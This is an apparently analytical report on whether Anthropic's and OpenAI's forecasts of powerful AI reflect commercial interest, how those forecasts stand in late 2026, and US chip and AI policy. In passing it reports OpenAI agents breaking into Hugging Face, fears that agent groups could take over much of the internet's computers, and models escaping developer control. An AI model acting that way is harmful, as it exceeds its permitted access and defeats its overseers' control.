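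Amodei's next big change had a cause that outsiders could examine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers. He published this about six weeks before Anthropic's public filing, when an alarming forecast might impress or frighten investors.

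Altman's record is less orderly. It includes remarks collected by Quartz and a 2026 Forbes interview quoted in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

| When | What Altman or OpenAI forecast |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI beyond experts in most fields, "conceivable" within ten years |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" |
| Late 2024 | AGI in 2025 |
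| December 2024 | AGI sooner than most people think, but it will "matter much less" |
| January 2025 | AGI "probably" by January 2029 |
| August 2025 | AGI "not a super useful term" |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence "almost certain" by the end of 2035 |
| 2026 | "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it" |

Days after the Forbes remark, he called it "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. His dates for superintelligence have stayed in the early to middle 2030s, but his dates for AGI varied, and as 2025 approached he mostly lowered what he expected AGI to do.

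OpenAI had an unusual financial interest in how AGI was defined. Under its agreement with Microsoft in early 2025, OpenAI's board could limit Microsoft's access to later technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. A looser definition would have let the board do this sooner. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any such declaration. No public evidence shows that Altman redefined AGI for this reason, but an official would have been wise to ask for a definition before relying on his forecast dates.

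### Positions that cost something

A company that gives up money to take a position probably has some motive besides money. But the sacrifice may be unrelated to the company's forecast, and it doesn't show that the forecast is right.

Anthropic refused to serve companies under Chinese control, and Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, several per cent of the company's annual revenue at the time. The refusal fits his stated fear that China would get powerful AI.

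The dispute with the Defense Department was riskier. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department labelled Anthropic a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the case ended. This is strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put a principle above revenue and political favour, but almost none about the forecast, because the dispute concerned how the military could use existing models.

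Opposing the moratorium on state AI laws hurt Anthropic's standing with the White House but cost it little money. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that the revenue exemption in laws such as California's SB 53 frees them from the burden. If they are right, the position may have cost Anthropic less than it cost its smaller competitors.

Some of these sacrifices may also benefit the company, so an outsider can't treat every one as a net loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he sees a similar effect with some customers. He presents this as a way to make the whole industry safer.

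Chip controls are the least convincing example of Anthropic sacrificing its own interests, because they also hurt its rivals and seem to have done Anthropic little harm. Amodei told Schneider in early 2025 that DeepSeek was "a new competitor" and that its future depended on how many chips it could get. He also said Anthropic was using Amazon's and Google's chips, so limits on Nvidia's exports threatened its own supply less.

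Commercial interest does not fully explain Amodei's support for the export controls. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei made his Davos remark about nuclear weapons and North Korea. A chief executive thinking only of money is unlikely to have insulted a new investor like that. Most likely, Amodei believes in the controls and they also suit his company.

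Amodei's September 2026 call to slow AI development could eventually hurt Anthropic's business more than any of his other positions, but so far it has done little harm. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to accept "embedded evaluators", outsiders who check its safety work with the same access as employees. The rest of the plan depended on other companies and governments joining, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A limit on everyone could preserve its lead. Amodei argues that slowing down alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. That may be true, but it means the proposal doesn't yet prove that Anthropic would sacrifice commercial advantage.

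The evidence against commercial influence is weaker for OpenAI. None of the five requests in its March 2025 letter would have burdened the company much, and most would have saved it money or trouble.

### Forecasters with less to gain

Most forecasters with no stake in AI companies gave later dates for powerful AI than the companies did. If they had given the same dates, no commercial motive would have been needed to explain the companies' forecasts. These forecasters include 2,778 published AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, volunteers who forecast public questions on the website Metaculus, and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events.

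| Forecasters | Chance by 2027 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | — | 2081 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 10% | 2047 |
| Metaculus, average of several AGI questions, December 2024 | 25% | 2031 |

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers considered machines that could outperform people at every task, a higher bar in some ways than Anthropic's, and because the two older surveys came before reasoning models. Still, a 10% to 25% chance by 2027 is compatible with the letter's claim that powerful AI "could" emerge by then, but it doesn't support "we expect" on Anthropic's website or "likely" in the *Wall Street Journal*.

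Outsiders' later dates don't prove that the companies skewed their own forecasts. Early access to new models can hardly explain a gap of decades, since people who work at AI companies see them only months before anyone else. A better explanation may be that the people who found AI companies are those who expect AI to change everything soon, and they can be sincere even when they are too optimistic. Amodei, for example, writes that he entered the field in 2014 because its progress had convinced him of how much AI would do for biology.

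Forecasts of powerful AI within a few years also came from at least one person who had turned down money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in early 2027.

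Not every executive with AI to sell forecast a near date. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI to start to emerge between 2030 and 2035. Google could pay for its research from advertising and had less need to excite investors, so his later date may still reflect incentives. But Hassabis also stood to gain a lot from enthusiasm about AI, which suggests that a commercial stake alone doesn't determine the date an executive forecasts.

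### Anthropic's draft bill

The evidence that commercial interest shaped the companies' policy demands is stronger than the evidence that it shaped their forecasts. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Nine days later Amodei called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

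The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe how it would work:

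1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and examine a company and its models. The company may pay them, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. If the department wants to stop the model, it makes its own detailed case to a federal court.
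4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and considers the harm that a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Hashim called this much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress had introduced in July. The FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's bill would let them certify themselves. Companies could then choose the least demanding evaluator. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not of failing to block it. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, so Calvin thought blocking one might become harder than under existing law.

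The bill also fits poorly with Anthropic's own forecasts. It would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself in 2027. A company that expects such rapid change has reason to want rules that officials can update quickly.

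Hashim thought the bill read as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. He also offered a less mercenary explanation, that Anthropic was trying to protect itself from officials it didn't trust, after the government had punished it over military contracts. Both motives are self-interested, but fear of arbitrary officials is also a legitimate reason to want a court involved. Hashim praised the bill's rules on company security and thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act by covering failures of containment and the automation of AI research.

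An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company agreed to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November Amodei proposed broader principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Those principles are stricter than the leaked bill, but he published them after the backlash, so they can't show what Anthropic would have asked for without the criticism.

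Politics also influenced what Anthropic asked for. By Amodei's account, the company had earlier requested only what seemed achievable in Washington, although he thought the situation called for more.

### What would settle the question

Private documents from before the letters would be the best evidence of whether commercial interest shaped the forecasts. Litigation has produced some on other subjects. In an October 2022 email, Altman told OpenAI's board that one approach to releasing models "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison reproduced it. It shows that Altman weighed the effect on competitors when he discussed releases, but it contains nothing about his forecasts.

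An email in which an executive expected AGI in 2035 while telling officials 2027 would show that the executive had deliberately slanted the forecast. So would drafts of Anthropic's web summary, if they showed that someone had changed "could" to "we expect" to attract attention. But if Anthropic's internal plans from early 2025 based its hiring, computing and security budgets on the assumption that powerful AI would arrive in 2027, it would be hard to argue that its executives had invented the date for the White House.

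Before each funding round or policy campaign, companies could record how likely they think powerful AI is by a given date and how they define it. They could then let an outsider compare that record with what they tell investors and officials. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could make this comparison if their access extended to the company's internal forecasts.

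## How the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Anthropic's two forecasts of powerful AI from March 2025 are still open. The one in its letter, "late 2026 or 2027", runs to the end of 2027, while the one in its web summary, "late 2026 or early 2027", ends in a few months. As of early December 2026, no AI system that outsiders had examined met Anthropic's whole definition, but models had met parts of it and had improved at mathematics far faster than almost anyone predicted.

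### Intellect

Among the fields in which Anthropic expected powerful AI to match Nobel Prize winners, the evidence is strongest for mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI solved two of those problems in 2026, the one on the equations of fluid flow in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

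On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) picked out several from his own field. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast method can approximate the answer even slightly better than existing methods do. Another is a way to multiply large numbers in fewer steps than a limit that had stood since the 1960s. A third answers a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected.

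The Riemann proof covers a more general version of the hypothesis and runs to 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved another famous conjecture on the same day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities that mathematicians calculate from a square grid of numbers using similar-looking formulas. A fairly short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the determinant of a large grid, but the companies proved that no such short sequence gives the permanent. Anthropic's version of the result is slightly stronger. That two rivals proved the same theorem within hours of each other suggests that more than one company's models have this ability.

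The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that Lean could check. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed.

These models still lacked some of what makes a great scientist. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the proof's central construction completely new, but the paper was so badly written that she needed an AI model to help her read it. At the time of the release, almost nobody had understood any of the October proofs. People had also chosen the questions that the models answered.

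AI has produced no results in biology comparable to its results in mathematics. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI had made gains in biology and physics similar to its gains in programming. But biologists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Testing an idea about a disease in a laboratory and then in patients takes years. A model could be as good at biology as at mathematics without anyone having had time to confirm it. It could also be much worse, and we can't tell which from its results in mathematics.

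Models did less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the latest measurements from the evaluation group METR and came out on the day of the Riemann proof. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR also asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised.

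Models have matched the best people in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but nobody has shown that they have done so in most disciplines.

### Working alone

Anthropic also expected powerful AI to work alone for hours, days or even weeks. METR measures something close to this, the *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too cautious.

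The 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had guessed how long a person would take. It has since added longer tasks and found that ability still grows exponentially. So on software with checkable results, models can do work that takes a person a day or more, but it is harder to establish that they can do work that takes weeks.

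Ordinary office work is a more direct test, because Anthropic compared powerful AI to "a highly capable employee". The research group Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including the two that lead its index of AI ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Some of that help may be compatible with Anthropic's forecast, which compares powerful AI to an ideal employee who asks for clarification. But the 88% doesn't separate answering the AI's questions from rescuing its failed attempts, which would count more against the forecast.

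The evidence on research is mixed. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 chooses experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. It could tell from each experiment's results whether it was on the right track, which may explain the apparent conflict with METR's finding about useless test designs. A person designing a new test gets no such feedback until colleagues try to use it.

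METR (2026) also assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, in September, before its release. METR considered the model a substantial advance on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research. METR had limited access to the model, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

### Screens, laboratories and robots

Powerful AI should be able to use any digital interface that a person uses for work. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed that models can navigate unfamiliar computer systems. Models seem weaker at tasks on a screen that changes quickly. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November debate in which the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted that models would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam in 2027. Since he doesn't expect this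 until next year, he presumably thinks today's models still fail at some combination of seeing, planning and clicking, though playing a game isn't the same as office work.

Anthropic's definition requires only that a model control physical equipment "through digital connections". In 2023 chemists at Carnegie Mellon University used GPT-4 to plan reactions and run them on robotic laboratory equipment, so on a literal reading models met this requirement before Anthropic wrote it. If the requirement means doing physical work as well as a person, models are still well short of it. Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

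### Milestones on the way to 2027

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to turn Anthropic's forecast into something people could check before the deadline. He took powerful AI to mean systems that can do three things:

- run AI research with practically no human help, at least as fast as people do;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most fields;
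- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast of early 2027 as wrong. He gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by then, mainly because that would require much faster progress than existing trends.

Greenblatt then worked backwards. He assumed that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress, and asked what would have to happen during 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027:

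| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Work AI does alone |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | — | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | — | All AI research and development |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. He also expected AI companies' revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that rate in July 2026.

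Progress during 2026 was clearly faster than he expected, though it is hard to say by how much. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's main finding, as reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

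The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, converts this into a 1.7-fold acceleration of AI progress due to AI alone. That is a much bigger effect than making engineers 1.7 times as fast, because coding is only one of the limits on progress. Greenblatt had estimated that engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's engineers are well past the fivefold speed-up in his September row.

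There are good reasons to be cautious about that. METR's estimate runs from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the estimate. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own in October, although Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said in late November that AI's help in building new models had become a major factor in its gains.

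METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more modest figure from a small pilot in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Both groups had AI, so the gain over working without it may be larger. But the pilot tested only one task, and a convenient one, because program speed is easy to measure.

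The December row is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. Google DeepMind's engineers were still steering most code changes in October, and they would not have needed to if AI could do all research engineering. Anthropic may be ahead of Google. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July, but that threshold is short of full automation. Greenblatt had also written that even if events matched his table up to June 2026, he would put only about 15% on powerful AI by early 2027. The forecast in Anthropic's web summary, worded as "we expect", will therefore probably prove wrong. The weaker claim in its letter, which says only "could", looks much more plausible than it did when Greenblatt wrote.

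### Five gigawatts and fifty

Anthropic's forecasts about electricity have done worse than its forecasts about AI's abilities. It forecast a five-gigawatt training cluster for 2027 but lowered the figure to two gigawatts four months later.

The lower figure looks closer. A reader who commented on Redwood Research's post projected that the largest training systems of 2026 would draw about a gigawatt, and that raw computing power was growing twelvefold every two years, or about 3.5-fold a year. Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more with each watt. Even if it grew as fast, the largest systems would draw about 3.5 gigawatts at the end of 2027, whereas reaching five gigawatts that year would take a fivefold increase. These projections come from one well-informed reader, and actual sites may differ.

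The 50 gigawatts was a target for the government, so missing it would not make Anthropic's forecast wrong. Google had cited an estimate that demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. If that estimate was right and half of the increase was in the United States, the country would have to add another 30 gigawatts in 2027 to reach the target. Chips were also in short supply, so electricity may not have been the main constraint.

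These missed forecasts affect the argument for haste more than the argument that powerful AI is coming. Models proved the Riemann hypothesis without a five-gigawatt cluster, which suggests that Anthropic overestimated how much electricity a given level of ability would need.

### One superpower or two

Nobody has powerful AI yet, so neither Amodei's unipolar world nor his bipolar one has arrived. But the lead of about two years that he hoped for looks unlikely. In January 2026 he described China as "second only to the United States" in AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Late in the year, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. An American company that paused for six months to make its models safe, as Amodei had suggested, could lose most or all of a lead that small.

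Distillation may explain much of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using American models' answers on an industrial scale to train their own models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered this the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

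If the official is right, Amodei's view of chips could be correct even though his conclusion about the lead was too hopeful. A developer that copies another model's abilities can skip much of the computing that went into discovering them, so its models can be nearly as good even if it has far fewer chips. The controls would still limit how many copies of a model China can run, but they would not keep China's best models years behind, which Amodei's unipolar world required them to do.

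Distillation also has a limit that favours Amodei. A Chinese company can copy only models it can query, and the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. If those models are now speeding up research, the gap between the two countries' best models may be growing even though the gap between their released models stays small. However, the AI Futures Project warned in November that if an American company soon trained a model able to replace all of its researchers, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model. Such a theft would undo the American lead in the situation where Amodei most wanted one.

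### OpenAI's prices, benchmarks and dates

Lehane's figure for the fall in AI prices, about tenfold a year, was if anything too cautious. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* cites another OpenAI employee, Dane Vahey, who put the fall at 99% over 18 months, or more than twentyfold a year. OpenAI's later figure of fortyfold is higher still. All of these numbers come from OpenAI, and Vahey's is for older models, so they are better evidence that prices are falling than of any exact rate.

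Lehane's claim that AI now needs only a year or two to beat a new benchmark has held up well. When Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, 14 months later. These scores are still weak evidence about jobs, because models that had mastered Epoch's mathematics failed at Epoch's own office work.

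The companies and their chief executives also made other dated forecasts. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it within a year. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists the 90% forecast and Altman's forecast of AI agents in the workforce as misses. The 90% forecast came true late, at least at Anthropic, where AI was doing 90% of the programming by January 2026. But the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of its usefulness. Greenblatt noted that when AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code, employees thought it made them only 20 to 40% faster.

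| Forecast | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | About four months late at Anthropic |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Altman: AI finds novel insights | 2026 | Correct |
| OpenAI: AI makes more significant discoveries | 2028 | Correct in mathematics, about two years early |
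| Altman: robots "may" do real-world tasks | 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic's web summary: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open, probably wrong |
| Anthropic's letter: powerful AI "could" emerge | Late 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI: automated AI research | March 2028 | Open |
| Anthropic's letter: powerful AI "will" arrive | January 2029 | Open |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the March 2028 date in late 2025 as one of the company's internal goals and said it might be quite wrong.

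### Who came closest

On 24 October 2026, before the Riemann proof, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group that had overestimated it, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

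Todd's own forecast of AI progress was far too low, though it was more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 94% by September 2026. Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which many people considered wild, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

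One of Todd's explanations is that people misread early scores. If ability improves steadily, a test score that doubles from 2% to 4% may keep doubling at the same pace, to 8%, 16% and 32%. Todd himself had treated small early gains as small progress.

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. That outcome fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society adopts technology slowly, but fits less well with Anthropic's expectation that larger economic effects would begin to appear in 2025.

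Todd has some stake in the result, because in March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of falling for chief executives' hype. His rule also comes from short-term forecasts and may not work for longer ones. If it is applied to Anthropic's letter anyway, the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026 become as many as 60. Powerful AI could then arrive as late as March 2030 without the company's forecast being further off than usual.

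A good record doesn't show that the companies were impartial, because a company can profit from a correct forecast that it sincerely believed, or exaggerate and turn out to be right by luck. AI companies also have some control over whether their forecasts come true. Pachocki's date for automated research, for example, is also a plan, and a forecast that attracts money and engineers makes its own success more likely.

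A missed forecast does not show bad faith either. The superforecasters had no AI to sell and still made some of the largest errors, in the opposite direction. Someone who honestly gives an event a 60% chance should expect to be wrong four times in ten. In an invented example, officials think a company is equally likely to be honest or exaggerating, and honest forecasts come true 60% of the time and exaggerated ones 30%. If the forecast fails, the chance that the company exaggerated rises from 50% to 64%. If it succeeds, the chance falls to 33%. A single result leaves plenty of doubt, and officials would learn more from a long series of forecasts with stated probabilities.

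### Full automation by 2027 or 2040

Forecasters still disagree widely about what comes next. The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecast dates later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. They then changed their minds because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speedup of AI research from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

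They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be close to what Anthropic calls powerful AI, and the letter's window ends at the same time.

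Several methods used by Lifland and colleagues agree on 2027, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. METR's report influenced the new forecast most, but its estimates range widely and some evidence is missing. Another method gives mid-2028, but it relies on AI company employees' reports of their own productivity, which they may overstate. Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by November at less than 4%. So METR's estimate may be too high, or the group's model of AI progress may have been badly wrong. The group has looked for faults in its model without reaching a firm conclusion.

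Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write that forecast, debated Erdil at the end of November. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They differ less about the next two years. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself to the point of surpassing every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's 20% estimate is consistent with his 2040 median because it leaves most of the probability for much later dates.

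They disagree mostly about whether AI's remaining weaknesses will disappear together or one at a time. If AI that is very good at research can quickly teach itself judgement, office work and physical skill, then the mathematical results of 2026 are a sign that these other abilities will follow soon. If each ability needs its own data, experiments and years of practice, models could go on proving theorems for a decade before they replace most employees. Patel, who hosted the debate, was surprised by how much the two men agreed on. Both men thought that even Erdil's 20% was high enough that governments needed a plan.

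## What the US government adopted and what it refused

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, doesn't contain the term AGI or a date for anything like it. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who signed the introduction, compared AI to the space race and wrote that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. A country wins that kind of race by selling its technology widely, so their position is closer to Brad Smith's argument about foreign customers than to Amodei's about a two-year lead.

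The Plan also says that AI is at an "early stage" and that slow adoption by large organisations limits its benefits more than any shortage of good models does. Narayanan and Kapoor had made much the same point three months earlier.

In a few places officials did allow for rapid progress. They expected the most powerful models to pose new risks "in the near future", particularly in cyberattacks and weapons development. They also wanted a new research office in the Labor Department to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs. But they recommended introducing middle-school pupils to trades such as electrical work, which would come too late to affect a race that ends in 2027. Officials could carry out almost all of the Plan without deciding whether powerful AI was two years away or fifteen.

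### The Plan beside the letters

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the plan's recommendations. The table lists them alongside requests the White House left out.

| Subject | In the Plan | Requested but missing |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Faster permits, federal land for data centres and power plants | Anthropic's 50 gigawatts by 2027; OpenAI's transmission law |
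| Testing | Evaluations in partnership with developers | Anthropic's compulsory tests if serious risks emerged |
| Chips | Location checks, closer monitoring of smuggling | Anthropic's restrictions on the H20 |
| State laws | Less federal money for states with burdensome AI rules | A federal law overriding state laws |
| Copyright | Nothing | Support for fair use |
| Federal purchasing | A shared system for choosing models | OpenAI's faster route through FedRAMP |
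| Lab security | Government help against hackers and insiders | Faster clearances for company staff |

The companies did best on energy. The White House proposed exempting many data centres from full environmental review and extending a fast-track permit process to all the larger ones. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order on data centre permits, which, unlike the Plan, binds agencies. But the Plan's section on the electric grid sets no target in gigawatts and no deadline.

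Besides a faster purchasing process, the White House wanted agencies to give AI tools to every employee whose work could benefit from them, which is close to what Anthropic had requested. It also added a condition, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had sought, that agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias".

The Plan also includes much of what Anthropic requested on security. It recommends collecting intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and writing security standards to help data centres withstand attacks by the most capable governments. Anthropic welcomed these parts and wrote that many of the Plan's recommendations reflected its letter. But it was disappointed that the White House had not required developers to publish their safety tests, and it objected to a government decision about chips from about a week earlier.

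### Chips

The government has loosened and tightened its chip controls several times since the letters:

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government tells Nvidia it can resume H20 sales | Looser |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia can sell the H200 to China | Looser |
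| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts sales to some foreign data centres | Tighter |

The department dropped the diffusion rule two days before exporters had to comply. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in tier 2. The decision removed the national caps that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had opposed, along with the rule on which Anthropic had based two of its requests.

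The April restriction on the H20 gave Anthropic what it wanted, but it lasted only three months (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Anthropic objected, but the administration then went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has the processing power of the H100 and more memory. The US had barred sales of the H100 to China since 2022.

It is unclear how many chips China has gained. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of licences that the Commerce Department had approved between December 2025 and May 2026. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the department approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send. The buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips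 to China* (2026) adds 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some buyers were added only after getting their licences.

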